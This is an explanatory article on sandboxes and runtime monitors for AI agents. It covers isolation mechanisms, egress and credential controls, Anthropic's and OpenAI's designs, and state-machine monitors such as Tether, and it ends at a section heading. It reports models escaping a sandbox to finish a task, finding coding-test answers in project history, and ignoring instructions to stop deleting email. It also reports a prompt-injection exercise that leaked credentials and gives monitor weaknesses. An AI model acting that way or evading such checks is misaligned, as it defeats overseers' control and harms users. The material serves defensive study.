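# Sandboxes and runtime monitors for AI systems, and why they are not enough alone

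## What are sandboxes and runtime monitors, and what are they for?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions such as running code, editing files or sending network requests. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and computing resources a program can reach. A runtime monitor observes a system while it runs and can allow, block, pause or report its actions. Both are technical constraints enforced by software or hardware, whereas other safeguards rely on instruction, training or the threat of a penalty.

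Engineers built sandboxes and runtime monitors for ordinary untrusted programs long before language models existed. They matter more now because AI agents act. *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, an April 2026 blog post from United Nations University, notes that an agent can take a wrong action as well as give a wrong answer. The post gives a hypothetical example in which each step looks reasonable to anyone who sees only the step before it. An agent fails to find an old email, so it rewrites its search script. The new script needs a missing software package, so the agent installs it. The installation breaks something else, and after a few more repairs the agent concludes that only a complete reinstallation of the system will help, and does not ask first.

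The other reason is commercial. Sandboxes and monitors restrict agents, but they also let companies give agents access that would otherwise be too risky. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing because companies keep giving agents more access. Engineers call the most damage a system could do with its current access its blast radius. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access is now routine.

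### One bug fix, from request to effect

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that returns the wrong date. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that works on the user's own machine, handles such a request. A surrounding program, the harness, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all this to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in the folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a message to the user and the turn ends.

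The model only produces text, and the harness runs the commands it requests. A monitor can therefore examine what the agent is attempting before a command runs. Once the command is running, the sandbox determines what it can reach.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in enough detail to follow the repair step by step. The agent opens the faulty file and changes a line. Its sandbox allows writing inside the project folder and blocks changes to anything outside it, so an agent that makes a mistake can damage the project but not the developer's system files. Then the agent runs the project's tests, which start other programs. The chipmaker NVIDIA points out in a company blog post that a check on tool calls misses what these programs do, because the application can neither see nor control a subprocess. The operating system can still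 control it, so Anthropic enforces the sandbox at that level, where the limits apply to every script and program that the command starts.

The tests need a package from the internet. The sandbox has no direct connection, only a route to a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and checks the destination against those the user has approved. This is an egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits which outside destinations it may contact. If the proxy refuses every destination not on its list, the list is called an allowlist. Claude Code's proxy is slightly less strict and asks the user about new destinations. Finally, the agent submits its repair to the shared repository. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the credential for the repository never enters the sandbox. Another proxy attaches it only after checking that the agent is submitting to the branch configured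 for the task.

If the agent had deleted the failing test instead of fixing the bug, the sandbox would have allowed it, because the test file is inside the project folder. A monitor might have stopped it. Claude Code has an optional "auto mode" in which a classifier, a model that labels commands as acceptable or unacceptable, reviews commands before they run. By Anthropic's own figures, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of what the company calls overeager actions. Those figures do not measure how well the classifier works against someone trying to fool it.

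Sandboxes are for prevention, and monitors are for detection. A credential that was never in the sandbox cannot leak out of it, and enforcing that boundary doesn't require judging what the agent is doing or why. But a sandbox cannot separate good edits from bad ones inside the permitted folder. A monitor can be used for that, though it will sometimes be wrong. Real components often do some of both jobs, like the proxy that inspects a submission before attaching the credential.

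A sandbox may cover only part of an agent. Codex's sandbox, Bolin notes, covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, so an agent described as running in a sandbox may have tools that the sandbox doesn't restrict.

### Why training and instructions are different

The developer could instead have written "never touch files outside this project" in the prompt, and the model would usually have complied. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore suspicious ones. Anthropic acknowledges that, because models are probabilistic, training and prompts change only what an agent tends to do, not what it is able to do.

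Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. In the company's own tests on a benchmark of such attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded against the model Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. When the attacker could adapt and try a hundred times, the figure rose to 5 or 6%. A tendency to resist attacks that often might be good enough for a chatbot, but it is hard to call it a limit on an agent that has credentials for a company's servers.

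A United Nations University post makes the same point about long tasks. An instruction to ask before doing anything dangerous can lose its influence, or the agent can put solving the immediate problem ahead of it. The post cites a widely circulated report by an AI security researcher at Meta, whose agent began deleting messages from an inbox and did not obey instructions to stop. The post recommends blocking risky actions or requiring approval for them, rather than relying on the model to ask permission. Codex uses both kinds of safeguard. Its prompt describes the sandbox to the model, while separate software enforces it. Removing the description would leave the model less informed but under the same restrictions.

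Classifiers don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic groups them with training and prompts, which makes sense in terms of reliability because all three are probabilistic. But a classifier that can block a command acts after the agent has requested it, and the block holds regardless of what the agent was inclined to do. Such a classifier is therefore a runtime monitor and a technical constraint, though a fallible one.

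### Where the harm comes from

Constraints have to cover harm from three sources, which Anthropic lists as user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse includes carelessness. The developer with the date bug might mean no harm and still tell the agent to bypass a check that is slowing the work down, or to run a destructive command without understanding it. An external attacker may hide instructions in a file that the agent reads, or attack the software around the agent by conventional means.

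Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have looked through a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic does not expect such behaviour to disappear as models improve. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes, but they are also better at reaching a goal by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

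The sources can be hard to tell apart while the agent is running. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher playing the attacker tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The model's reading of what its user wanted failed as a safeguard because the instruction did come from the user. Egress controls and a file boundary that keeps credentials out of reach don't depend on knowing who originated an action, and Anthropic concluded that only environmental controls like these could have prevented this.

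### Three things called a sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox is the boundary around a running program, as described above, but the word is now used well beyond security. AI researchers also use it for test environments, including simulators in which a robot can fail without breaking anything. Regulators use it for a trial, supervised by an authority, in which a company tries out a product on a limited scale. The EU's AI Act provides for such trials. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) argues that the shared name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence that different sandboxes produce.

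Success in one sense of "sandbox" is weak evidence of success in the others. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot controller that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulation idealised how the gripper gives under pressure. A regulator's trial produces approvals, reports and guidance, but cannot by itself validate the technology. A security boundary can hold perfectly even if the agent inside it does its job badly. When a company announces that it ran a model "in a sandbox", it may be claiming that the model could not reach anything important, or only that it behaved well in a simulation. For an agent working on live systems, the sense that matters is the security boundary.

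### From confined programs to confined AI

The security sense dates from a time when many customers shared one computer. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could give private data to someone else's program without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would prevent this. Lampson rejected it as impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. He suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might do better to limit its rate.

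Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, worked on a smaller scale, altering the code of a distrusted module so that it could not write or jump to memory outside its own area. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, credited that work with the term "sandboxing" and used it to mean confining a program to a restricted environment within which it can do as it likes. Their tool, Janus, confined the helper programs that web browsers opened to display downloaded documents. It was both a monitor and a sandbox, because it intercepted system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and refused any that no rule expressly allowed. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that Janus suited only programs that need few privileges, and they expected browsers to be harder to confine because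 browsers need broad access to the network. A coding agent is even harder to confine because it has to run code it has just written.

Writers on advanced AI worried instead that a sufficiently clever system might find holes in its container or talk its keepers into opening it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested the second possibility through role-play. He played the AI, other people played gatekeepers with a financial reason to keep him in, and he persuaded them to let him out. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) recount this experiment in *The AGI Containment Problem* and treat a confined AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities) as a special case of untrusted code. They consider no existing mechanism enough alone, so they call for defence in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that one can hold when another fails.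 They include tripwires among these safeguards, which are runtime checks that shut the system down if it misbehaves. They also argue that a test environment needs its own security boundary, because a test of whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

Few people worked on containing AI at first. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) reported that essentially no work existed on preventing a confined AI from hacking its way to the internet, though it said cybersecurity tools should help a good deal. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites a general consensus among researchers that nobody can keep an AI confined permanently, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless".

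Chalmers's remark is about a system that lets no information out. Every useful sandbox fails that standard by design, because results such as the repaired date function have to leave it. The role-play tested human gatekeepers, so it is weak evidence about software boundaries. The remark and the role-play show that a sandbox for a useful agent needs openings and that somebody has to decide what may pass through them, but not that limiting the damage a working agent can do is futile.

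### What constraints leave to others

Babcock and colleagues wrote that the container supplies the mechanism and the developers have to determine the policy. Someone must choose the allowlist, for example, and decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

Lampson had already noticed that, besides leaking data, a program can injure its customer by not performing as advertised. He knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, but the wrong outputs give the customer evidence to support a claim for restitution. A leak usually leaves no such evidence, which is why Lampson wanted technical safeguards against leaks in particular. In the date function example, a sandbox can make sure that the agent submits its repair only to the right branch. But a faulty repair could corrupt a client's records without any boundary failing, and the client would then need someone to hold responsible.

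That kind of responsibility comes from the rest of the governance regime. The regime combines the technical constraints, laws, company commitments and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Laws are rules that a state makes and backs with penalties or liability. Self-regulation consists of commitments that companies adopt voluntarily and mostly police themselves. Norms are shared expectations about proper conduct, which colleagues, customers and competitors uphold through approval and blame.

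A technical constraint can determine what an agent is able to reach on a particular system, and a monitor can catch some of what the agent attempts there. Neither ensures that a company will install it, or keep it switched on when a competitor is moving faster. It is an open question how much technical constraints can do to keep agents safe, and how much has to come from law, commitments and norms.

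## How is a sandbox for an AI agent built?

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information on shared computers. Two of them still describe most of what a sandbox has to do. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system should check every access to every object. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that least privilege became a staple of security practice while complete mediation "failed to thrive". A sandbox for an AI agent needs both, because a short list of permissions does little to limit an agent that can also get access without being checked.

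### What the two principles demand of an agent

The agent that repaired the date function needs to write to the project folder, run the tests, download a package and submit its work to one branch. It doesn't need the developer's email or the passwords to the company's servers. Under least privilege it would have neither, so a mistake or a malicious instruction could do less damage. If someone did misuse a privilege, investigators would also have fewer programs to examine, because fewer would have held it.

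But applying least privilege requires knowing beforehand what a job needs. That is feasible for an airline's booking program but much harder for an agent, which may discover halfway through a repair that it needs a tool nobody mentioned. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (2026), the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains that he rejected AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows for applications whose needs are known from the start, because Codex runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs the model chooses. In practice, designers give an agent a general working area and accept that it will hold some privileges it never uses.

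Complete mediation means that the sandbox controls every relevant effect the agent can have. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an operating system. The model is an untrusted user, the tools are the system calls available to that user, and the software around the model is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, devices and the network. A kernel has to enforce its rules however its users behave, and Pirch and colleagues want agent software to do the same even when an attacker has manipulated the model. They add that a sandbox is effective only if its mediation is complete. For example, restricting the agent's web browser achieves little if the agent can reach the same sites from the command line.

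Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents of the type popularized by OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that users extend with third-party add-ons. They rated only NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent inside a sandbox, as fully implementing both sandboxing and network filtering. The other three had partial sandboxing, and two had no network filtering. They excluded coding agents such as Claude Code, whose developers control the environment more tightly, so the results do not carry over to the designs described below.

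Mediation also has to begin early enough. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers start-up, recovery and shutdown. Anthropic had to change Claude Code because, at start-up, it processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's settings could take effect without the user's consent.

### Isolation mechanisms, from weakest to strongest

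A program must make a system call to do anything other than pure computation, as Krzyzanowski (2020) explains in *Application Sandboxing*. Opening a file, contacting a server and starting another program all require one. Isolation mechanisms differ in how many of these calls reach the kernel of the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. When fewer calls reach that kernel, an attacker can try to exploit fewer of its flaws.

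The lightest mechanisms run the agent's commands directly on the host and have the kernel refuse some of their system calls. On Linux, a filter called seccomp does this for a process and every process it starts. The original version, from 2005, let a process do little more than read and write files that were already open, which is enough for a calculation but not for a coding agent. Developers can now choose which calls to permit and can check some of the values passed with them. However, the filter cannot read text that a call only points to, and file names are passed this way. Seccomp can stop a program from opening any files, but it cannot permit one file and refuse another by name.

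Namespaces, another Linux feature, give a process its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. A process cannot open a file that is missing from its view. Apple's equivalent on macOS, Seatbelt, uses rules instead, which can match patterns in file names. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a tool that builds a restricted environment from namespaces, and Codex adds a seccomp filter.

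With all of these, the host's kernel enforces the boundary. Janus, the 1996 tool that confined browser helpers, made its decisions in a separate program. According to Krzyzanowski, that program had to keep its own record of which files were open and which folder each process was working in, and conditions could change between its check and the kernel's action. A kernel that does the checking itself needs no second record. But the confined commands still share that kernel with the host, along with any of the user's files that no rule excludes.

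A container uses namespaces and related kernel features to build a complete private environment with its own files and network address. It starts faster than a virtual machine because no second operating system has to boot. The host's kernel again enforces the boundary, and every container on the machine shares that kernel, so a kernel flaw that one container can trigger may expose the others. In that respect a container is not clearly stronger than a well-filtered process. Its advantage is that it starts without the user's files and receives only what someone adds. A process sandbox starts with the user's whole machine and takes things away, so the agent may still be able to reach something the designer overlooked, which a container would have left out.

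gVisor, an open-source program, places a substitute kernel between the container and the host. This substitute, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the host but answers the container's system calls as a kernel would. gVisor's developers emphasise that it does not pass those calls through. When the agent's code asks for something, the Sentry does the work and makes only limited requests of its own to the host kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the purpose as extra defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs. The developers wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. They also put a second layer of protection around it, so that, according to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw in the Sentry alone is by design not enough to reach the host. The host kernel remains shared, though the container can reach much less of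 it.

A virtual machine has a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical one, enforces the boundary between the virtual machine and the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to control the host. However, the virtual machine and the host share the hardware, the hypervisor and any folder or connection that someone has opened between them. Virtual machines also start more slowly and are harder to monitor. Anthropic's business customers found that the security software on their employees' computers could not monitor anything inside the virtual machine, and they now have to rely on activity logs retrieved afterwards.

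This ranking measures resistance to attacks on the isolation software, not how much the designer has let into the sandbox. gVisor's developers warn users to be careful about what data they make available to a container, because gVisor is not a tool for limiting a service's access. If a company puts its entire customer database inside a virtual machine with an agent, the agent can still delete the database, even though the machine is strongly isolated from the host.

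### The file, network, credential and resource boundaries

File rules usually treat reading and writing differently. Wiesen describes a default for Codex that lets the agent read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in its working folder. Broad read access is convenient because build tools and software libraries are spread across a developer's machine, but it often also lets the agent read private files unrelated to its task. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, explains how users can block the agent from reading particular files, such as those that hold secrets.

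Anthropic argues that file and network limits don't work without each other. An agent that can read widely is safe only if it cannot send what it reads to anyone. A manipulated agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys that give access to other machines. If its file access were unrestricted instead, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access that way.

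The simplest network rule is to allow no connection, which is the default for commands that Codex runs. Most real tasks need some access, which an allowlist can restrict to approved destinations. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a rule for a site excludes its subdomains unless the user includes them, and a rule that forbids a destination overrides one that permits it. Users have to turn on this filtering separately. If they turn on network access without it, commands can contact any outside address directly. OpenAI says that its check on which address a site's name resolves to reduces one known risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends controlling outbound traffic at a lower level for anyone who expects that kind of attack.

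Codex handles web searches separately from commands, which lets the agent look up an error message while its commands stay offline. By default, its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so the agent reads less text that someone could have recently planted. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Credentials are handled differently because a designer can often keep them out of the sandbox altogether. A secret leaks when code inside the sandbox obtains it and sends it out. Network rules are meant to block the sending, but they sometimes fail. If the secret never enters the sandbox, code there can't obtain it, so it stays safe from that code even when the network rules have a hole.

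The agent may still need to do things that require a credential. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, written for developers who build their own agents, recommends using a credential broker. Like the proxy that attaches Claude Code's repository credential, the broker runs outside the sandbox, and it adds the secret only to requests for approved destinations. *Sandbox security* warns against keeping the secret in a secure store and copying it into the sandbox when the agent needs it. Any code the agent writes could then read the copy.

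The sandbox usually has to contain a credential more limited than the user's own. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic supplies one that works only with its own proxy. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, gets a separate token for each session. The token has reduced permissions and can be revoked without affecting the user's own login. Someone who stole either credential would gain much less than the user's full access.

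The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex makes secrets available while a setup program installs what the project needs, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. This protects them only if the setup program doesn't leave a copy in a file.

Keeping a secret outside the sandbox stops the agent from stealing it, but not from misusing the access it provides. If a broker adds a database password to every request, the agent can delete records without seeing the password. So a broker should also check what each request does. Claude Code's proxy, for example, verifies the branch before passing on a submission.

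Resource limits keep a program from filling a machine's memory or occupying its processors, which can stop everyone else's work even if the program never reads or changes their files. Saltzer and Schroeder already counted this kind of disruption as a security violation, alongside theft and tampering. On Linux, control groups cap the processor time and memory that a set of processes can use. These caps matter most on servers that run many customers' agents side by side, and less on a laptop whose owner can close the program.

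### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of three products. In a May 2026 account, it explains these choices mainly by who the users are and whose machine is at risk.

The chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's computer. The container's file system lasts for one session. This setup limits the damage the agent can do, but it also limits the range of tasks, since the agent cannot access the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions. Anthropic's main concern is the conventional one of protecting its own servers, and protecting its customers from one another. The engineers spent most of their review effort on the parts they had written themselves, reasoning that gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attack by well-resourced opponents.

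Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine, with their files and tools. At first it had no sandbox. It could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs that users were tiring of the permission prompts and paying less attention to them. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, where the agent can work without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

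That figure comes from Anthropic's internal use of the product, and the company does not give the number of users or the period. It shows that most of the earlier questions concerned actions that fit inside the sandbox, but it does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. The safety benefit also assumes that people who face about a sixth as many questions consider each one more carefully, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed by counting the questions.

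One weakness of this arrangement is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command, so a careless approval can let a command run with no sandbox. Anthropic accepts this for developers, who can usually read a shell command and judge its risk. Cowork's users are office workers, many of whom cannot, so Anthropic concluded that their boundary should be absolute and always on.

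The first version of Cowork therefore put the entire agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folder that the user selects and a folder of Claude settings. Passwords stay in the host's password store. The user can make a shared folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees may share. Two of the six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained complete control inside the virtual machine. In this version, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception.

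When the agent ran entirely inside the virtual machine, the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start, and the agent could not help diagnose the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop, which queries the model and handles its tool calls, to the host. The code that the agent runs stayed inside the virtual machine. The agent can now respond even when the virtual machine crashes.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still enforces the file and network rules on that code. This seems right for the code, but the loop also handles untrusted text, such as files and web pages, and any flaw in the loop would now be in a program on the user's own computer. Anthropic published no test comparing the two versions.

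It also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are small programs that connect Cowork to other software through a common standard called MCP. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, tended to break when the machine was updated, and could not reach programs on the host such as databases. They now run on the host like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to permit. Each permitted server is a route to the host that the virtual machine does not control, so the damage Cowork can do depends partly on which servers administrators permit.

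The table follows Anthropic's own comparison.

| Product | Sandbox | Cost of isolation | Reliance on the user | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on a server | Starting a container | Not applicable | The server-side container |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine | Low delay | User must be able to interpret shell commands | The local workspace |
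| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's machine | Booting a full virtual machine | Not applicable | The folder the user shares |

Two entries are slightly too favorable. Cowork's users do not have to judge commands, but they choose which folder to share and which outside services to connect, and a poor choice increases the harm the agent could do. Claude Code's sandbox confines writing to the workspace but permits reading outside it. This limits what the agent can damage on the machine to the workspace, but the secrecy of the user's other files depends on the network rules.

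### How OpenAI confines Codex

Codex does much the same job as Claude Code, and its sandbox uses the same parts on macOS and Linux. OpenAI presents the sandbox and an approval policy as separate controls. The sandbox sets what commands can do, and the approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. Users choose among three sandbox modes. Read-only lets the agent inspect files, and workspace-write, the usual mode for local work, lets it edit the project and run routine commands. The third mode, which has the word "danger" in its name, removes the file and network limits.

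Even in workspace-write mode, OpenAI makes the project's version history and the folder of Codex settings read-only. This applies the principle of least privilege within the workspace. The agent can change the code, but it can't quietly rewrite the record of earlier changes or the rules for its next session.

Windows was harder because it offers no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. When Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. He considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, and acknowledged that it would be a much stronger boundary. He rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's actual project and with the user's own tools, and because home editions of Windows do not include it. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork, where the user can hand over a single folder,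 which is much easier than handing over a developer's working environment.

Wiesen's first prototype avoided asking for administrator rights. It limited writing effectively by requiring that both the user and the sandbox have permission for every change to a file. The network limit was much weaker. It used settings that made common tools fail when they tried to connect. He calls this limit only "advisory", since any program that did not consult those settings could connect anyway, as many harmless programs would have. Nothing checked the connections themselves, so the limit was not a boundary by the standard of complete mediation.

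Windows has a firewall that can do the checking, but it could not single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's own account. The current design therefore creates two extra accounts on the machine. Commands that should stay offline run under one of them, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. This makes the software more complicated and requires administrator rights during setup. OpenAI recommends this version but keeps the one that doesn't need administrator rights as a fallback. If the fallback still limits the network as the prototype did, the sandbox is weaker on machines that use it.

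Codex's usual sandbox may not work when a user runs Codex inside their own container. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning the sandbox off and relying on the container, but only for projects the user trusts. The container protects the rest of the computer but not what is inside the container, including the credentials Codex uses.

OpenAI advises developers who build agents on its platform to isolate those agents more strongly than Codex is isolated on a laptop. It recommends running them in isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, with separate environments for customers whose data must not mix. This is easier for a company building a new service than for a developer with years of tools installed on one machine.

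### What each permission costs

A sandbox can make an agent both safer and more useful, as it did for Codex's Windows users. Safety and usefulness conflict when someone has to decide what the sandbox should allow. An agent with network access can fetch a missing package, but it can also send the project's files to a stranger. Write access to a live database lets it correct a customer's record or corrupt thousands of records.

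Designers can improve this trade-off by dividing permissions more finely. Cowork's option to let an agent write files but not delete them keeps most of the usefulness of write access and removes one kind of irreversible damage, though the agent may still be able to overwrite a file with nonsense. Anthropic observes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to live systems. But finer permissions take effort to design, and people have to understand them. Pirch and colleagues expect users will tend to grant agents more access than a task needs, as they already do with phone apps.

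Dividing permissions doesn't help when a useful action and a harmful one need the same access. An agent that repairs code, for example, must be able to change it. If the potential damage is still too great, a developer can restrict who gets the model. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great to release the model. It expects to release models of similar ability more broadly as other organisations strengthen their critical systems, which would reduce the damage an agent could do with the same permissions.

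## How does a runtime monitor decide what to stop?

Complete mediation predates Saltzer and Schroeder's list. A panel advising the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it assumed that some of them would write hostile programs. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed putting a reference monitor between those programs and everything they might use. The monitor compares each attempt to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The report presents this list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

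He set three requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof. The system must always invoke it, and any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system's own code ran on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

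### Do AI monitors meet the three requirements?

Many AI monitors check only an agent's tool calls. As NVIDIA noted, they miss what a command's subprocesses do, so they are not "always invoked." *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor at the edge of the agent's isolated environment. The agent can reach the outside only through this monitor, which checks everything that leaves. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the system calls a tool makes while it runs, so the monitor can refuse one harmful operation and let the rest of the script continue.

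Claude Code's auto mode exempts some actions from its classifier. By Anderson's reasoning, the rules that grant those exemptions are part of the monitor, and Anthropic seems to agree. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approves some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. Auto mode doesn't apply the broad rules, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that could do the most damage.

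Pirch and colleagues found that in all four agents they studied, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who took over the text processing could therefore tamper with the file controls without having to get past another barrier. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about tool calls, requires the operator to protect both the monitor and the path by which approved calls reach the tools. A monitor that is itself a language model can also fail without anyone altering its code, because text it reads may cause it to wrongly approve something.

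A language model fails the third requirement because nobody can check its response to every possible command. Developers instead measure how often it is wrong. Anderson was sceptical of relying on tests even for ordinary software. He wrote that when a team of hired attackers finds no flaw, the security of the system is still unknown.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tries to meet the requirement by keeping language models out of the decision. The researchers wrote their monitor's rules in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties of the resulting policy. One is that data labeled "secret" never enters the agent's context (the text the model works from) during a run the monitor allows. The proofs apply to an abstract description of what the agent did, which another component produces from system calls. The researchers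 could only test that component. In their tests, an attacking agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third. This is good evidence that they fixed the flaws they found, but Anderson's objection still applies to flaws they did not find.

### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor compares each action with a list. It receives the tool's name and inputs, and acts before the tool runs. The comparison takes almost no time and needs no model. Codex's rules on permitted sites and Claude Code's list of tools that are always safe to run both work this way.

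A fixed rule doesn't take the agent's earlier actions into account. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to upload a status report to an outside site. It uploads the report, copies a confidential list of the company's servers into the report file, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second leaks the list. A rule based only on the command has to permit both or forbid both.

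### Rules that keep a record

To enforce rules that depend on earlier actions, a monitor can be a state machine, which keeps a record of what has happened and uses it to decide each action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines such a monitor by a starting state, a function that takes the current state and a proposed tool call and returns a decision, and a function that updates the state after each step. Two states are enough to enforce "no network request after reading a secret file": clear, before the agent reads such a file, and exposed, after it does.

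| Current state | Proposed action | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Read an ordinary file | Allow | Clear |
| Clear | Make a network request | Allow | Clear |
| Clear | Read a secret file | Allow | Exposed |
| Exposed | Read any file | Allow | Exposed |
| Exposed | Make a network request | Block | Exposed |

Suppose the agent repairing the date function downloads a package, opens a file of passwords while looking for a setting, and then needs a second package. The monitor allows the first download and blocks the second, although both are harmless. It cannot determine whether the second request carries a password, so it treats that request, and every later one in the session, as if it does.

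The same structure can enforce other rules. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models a monitor that removes certain tools after the agent reads something from an untrusted source. Agenra can count attempts against a quota. It counts an approved attempt even if the tool then fails, because the monitor may have no information about the outcome.

Tether reduces needless blocking by attaching the record to individual files as well as to the agent. In the status report example, the server list starts out labeled "sensitive" and the report "public". Copying the list into the report changes the report's label to "sensitive", so the next attempt to upload it fails. The label follows the data even if the agent passes it through several temporary files first. The agent can still upload other public files, because a copy command moves data between files without the model reading it.

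Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the real file system and records its system calls to find out what it does. It holds each network request at a proxy until the monitor decides whether to allow it. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise it discards them. None of this requires a language model, but the recording slowed the researchers' experiments considerably. They suggest replacing their tracing tool with a faster one.

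System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether any of the first file ended up in the second. Tether treats the second file as if it contains data from the first. This causes false alarms, for instance when an agent searches a whole disk for a word and the search program opens a secret file along the way. Such reads accounted for 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms on two collections of recorded agent runs. Most of the others came from agents making changes to protected system files that were not part of the task, which some users would want to know about.

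Sistla and colleagues report that Tether blocked all 344 attack runs and 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless runs across both collections. They excluded runs containing actions that Tether cannot trace, so the perfect score applies only to attacks of a kind it was built to detect. They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on unfamiliar work.

The researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same recordings. With its default instructions, it caught 91.6% of the attack runs and wrongly blocked something in 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it their own written policy, wrong blocks fell to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks because it sometimes allowed requests to destinations that the policy did not list. The choice of runs favoured Tether, but this result doesn't depend on that. A language model can apply a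 written rule inconsistently, while a state machine applies its rules every time, though according to Agenra's description it can enforce only the rules someone has written.

### The classifier in Claude Code

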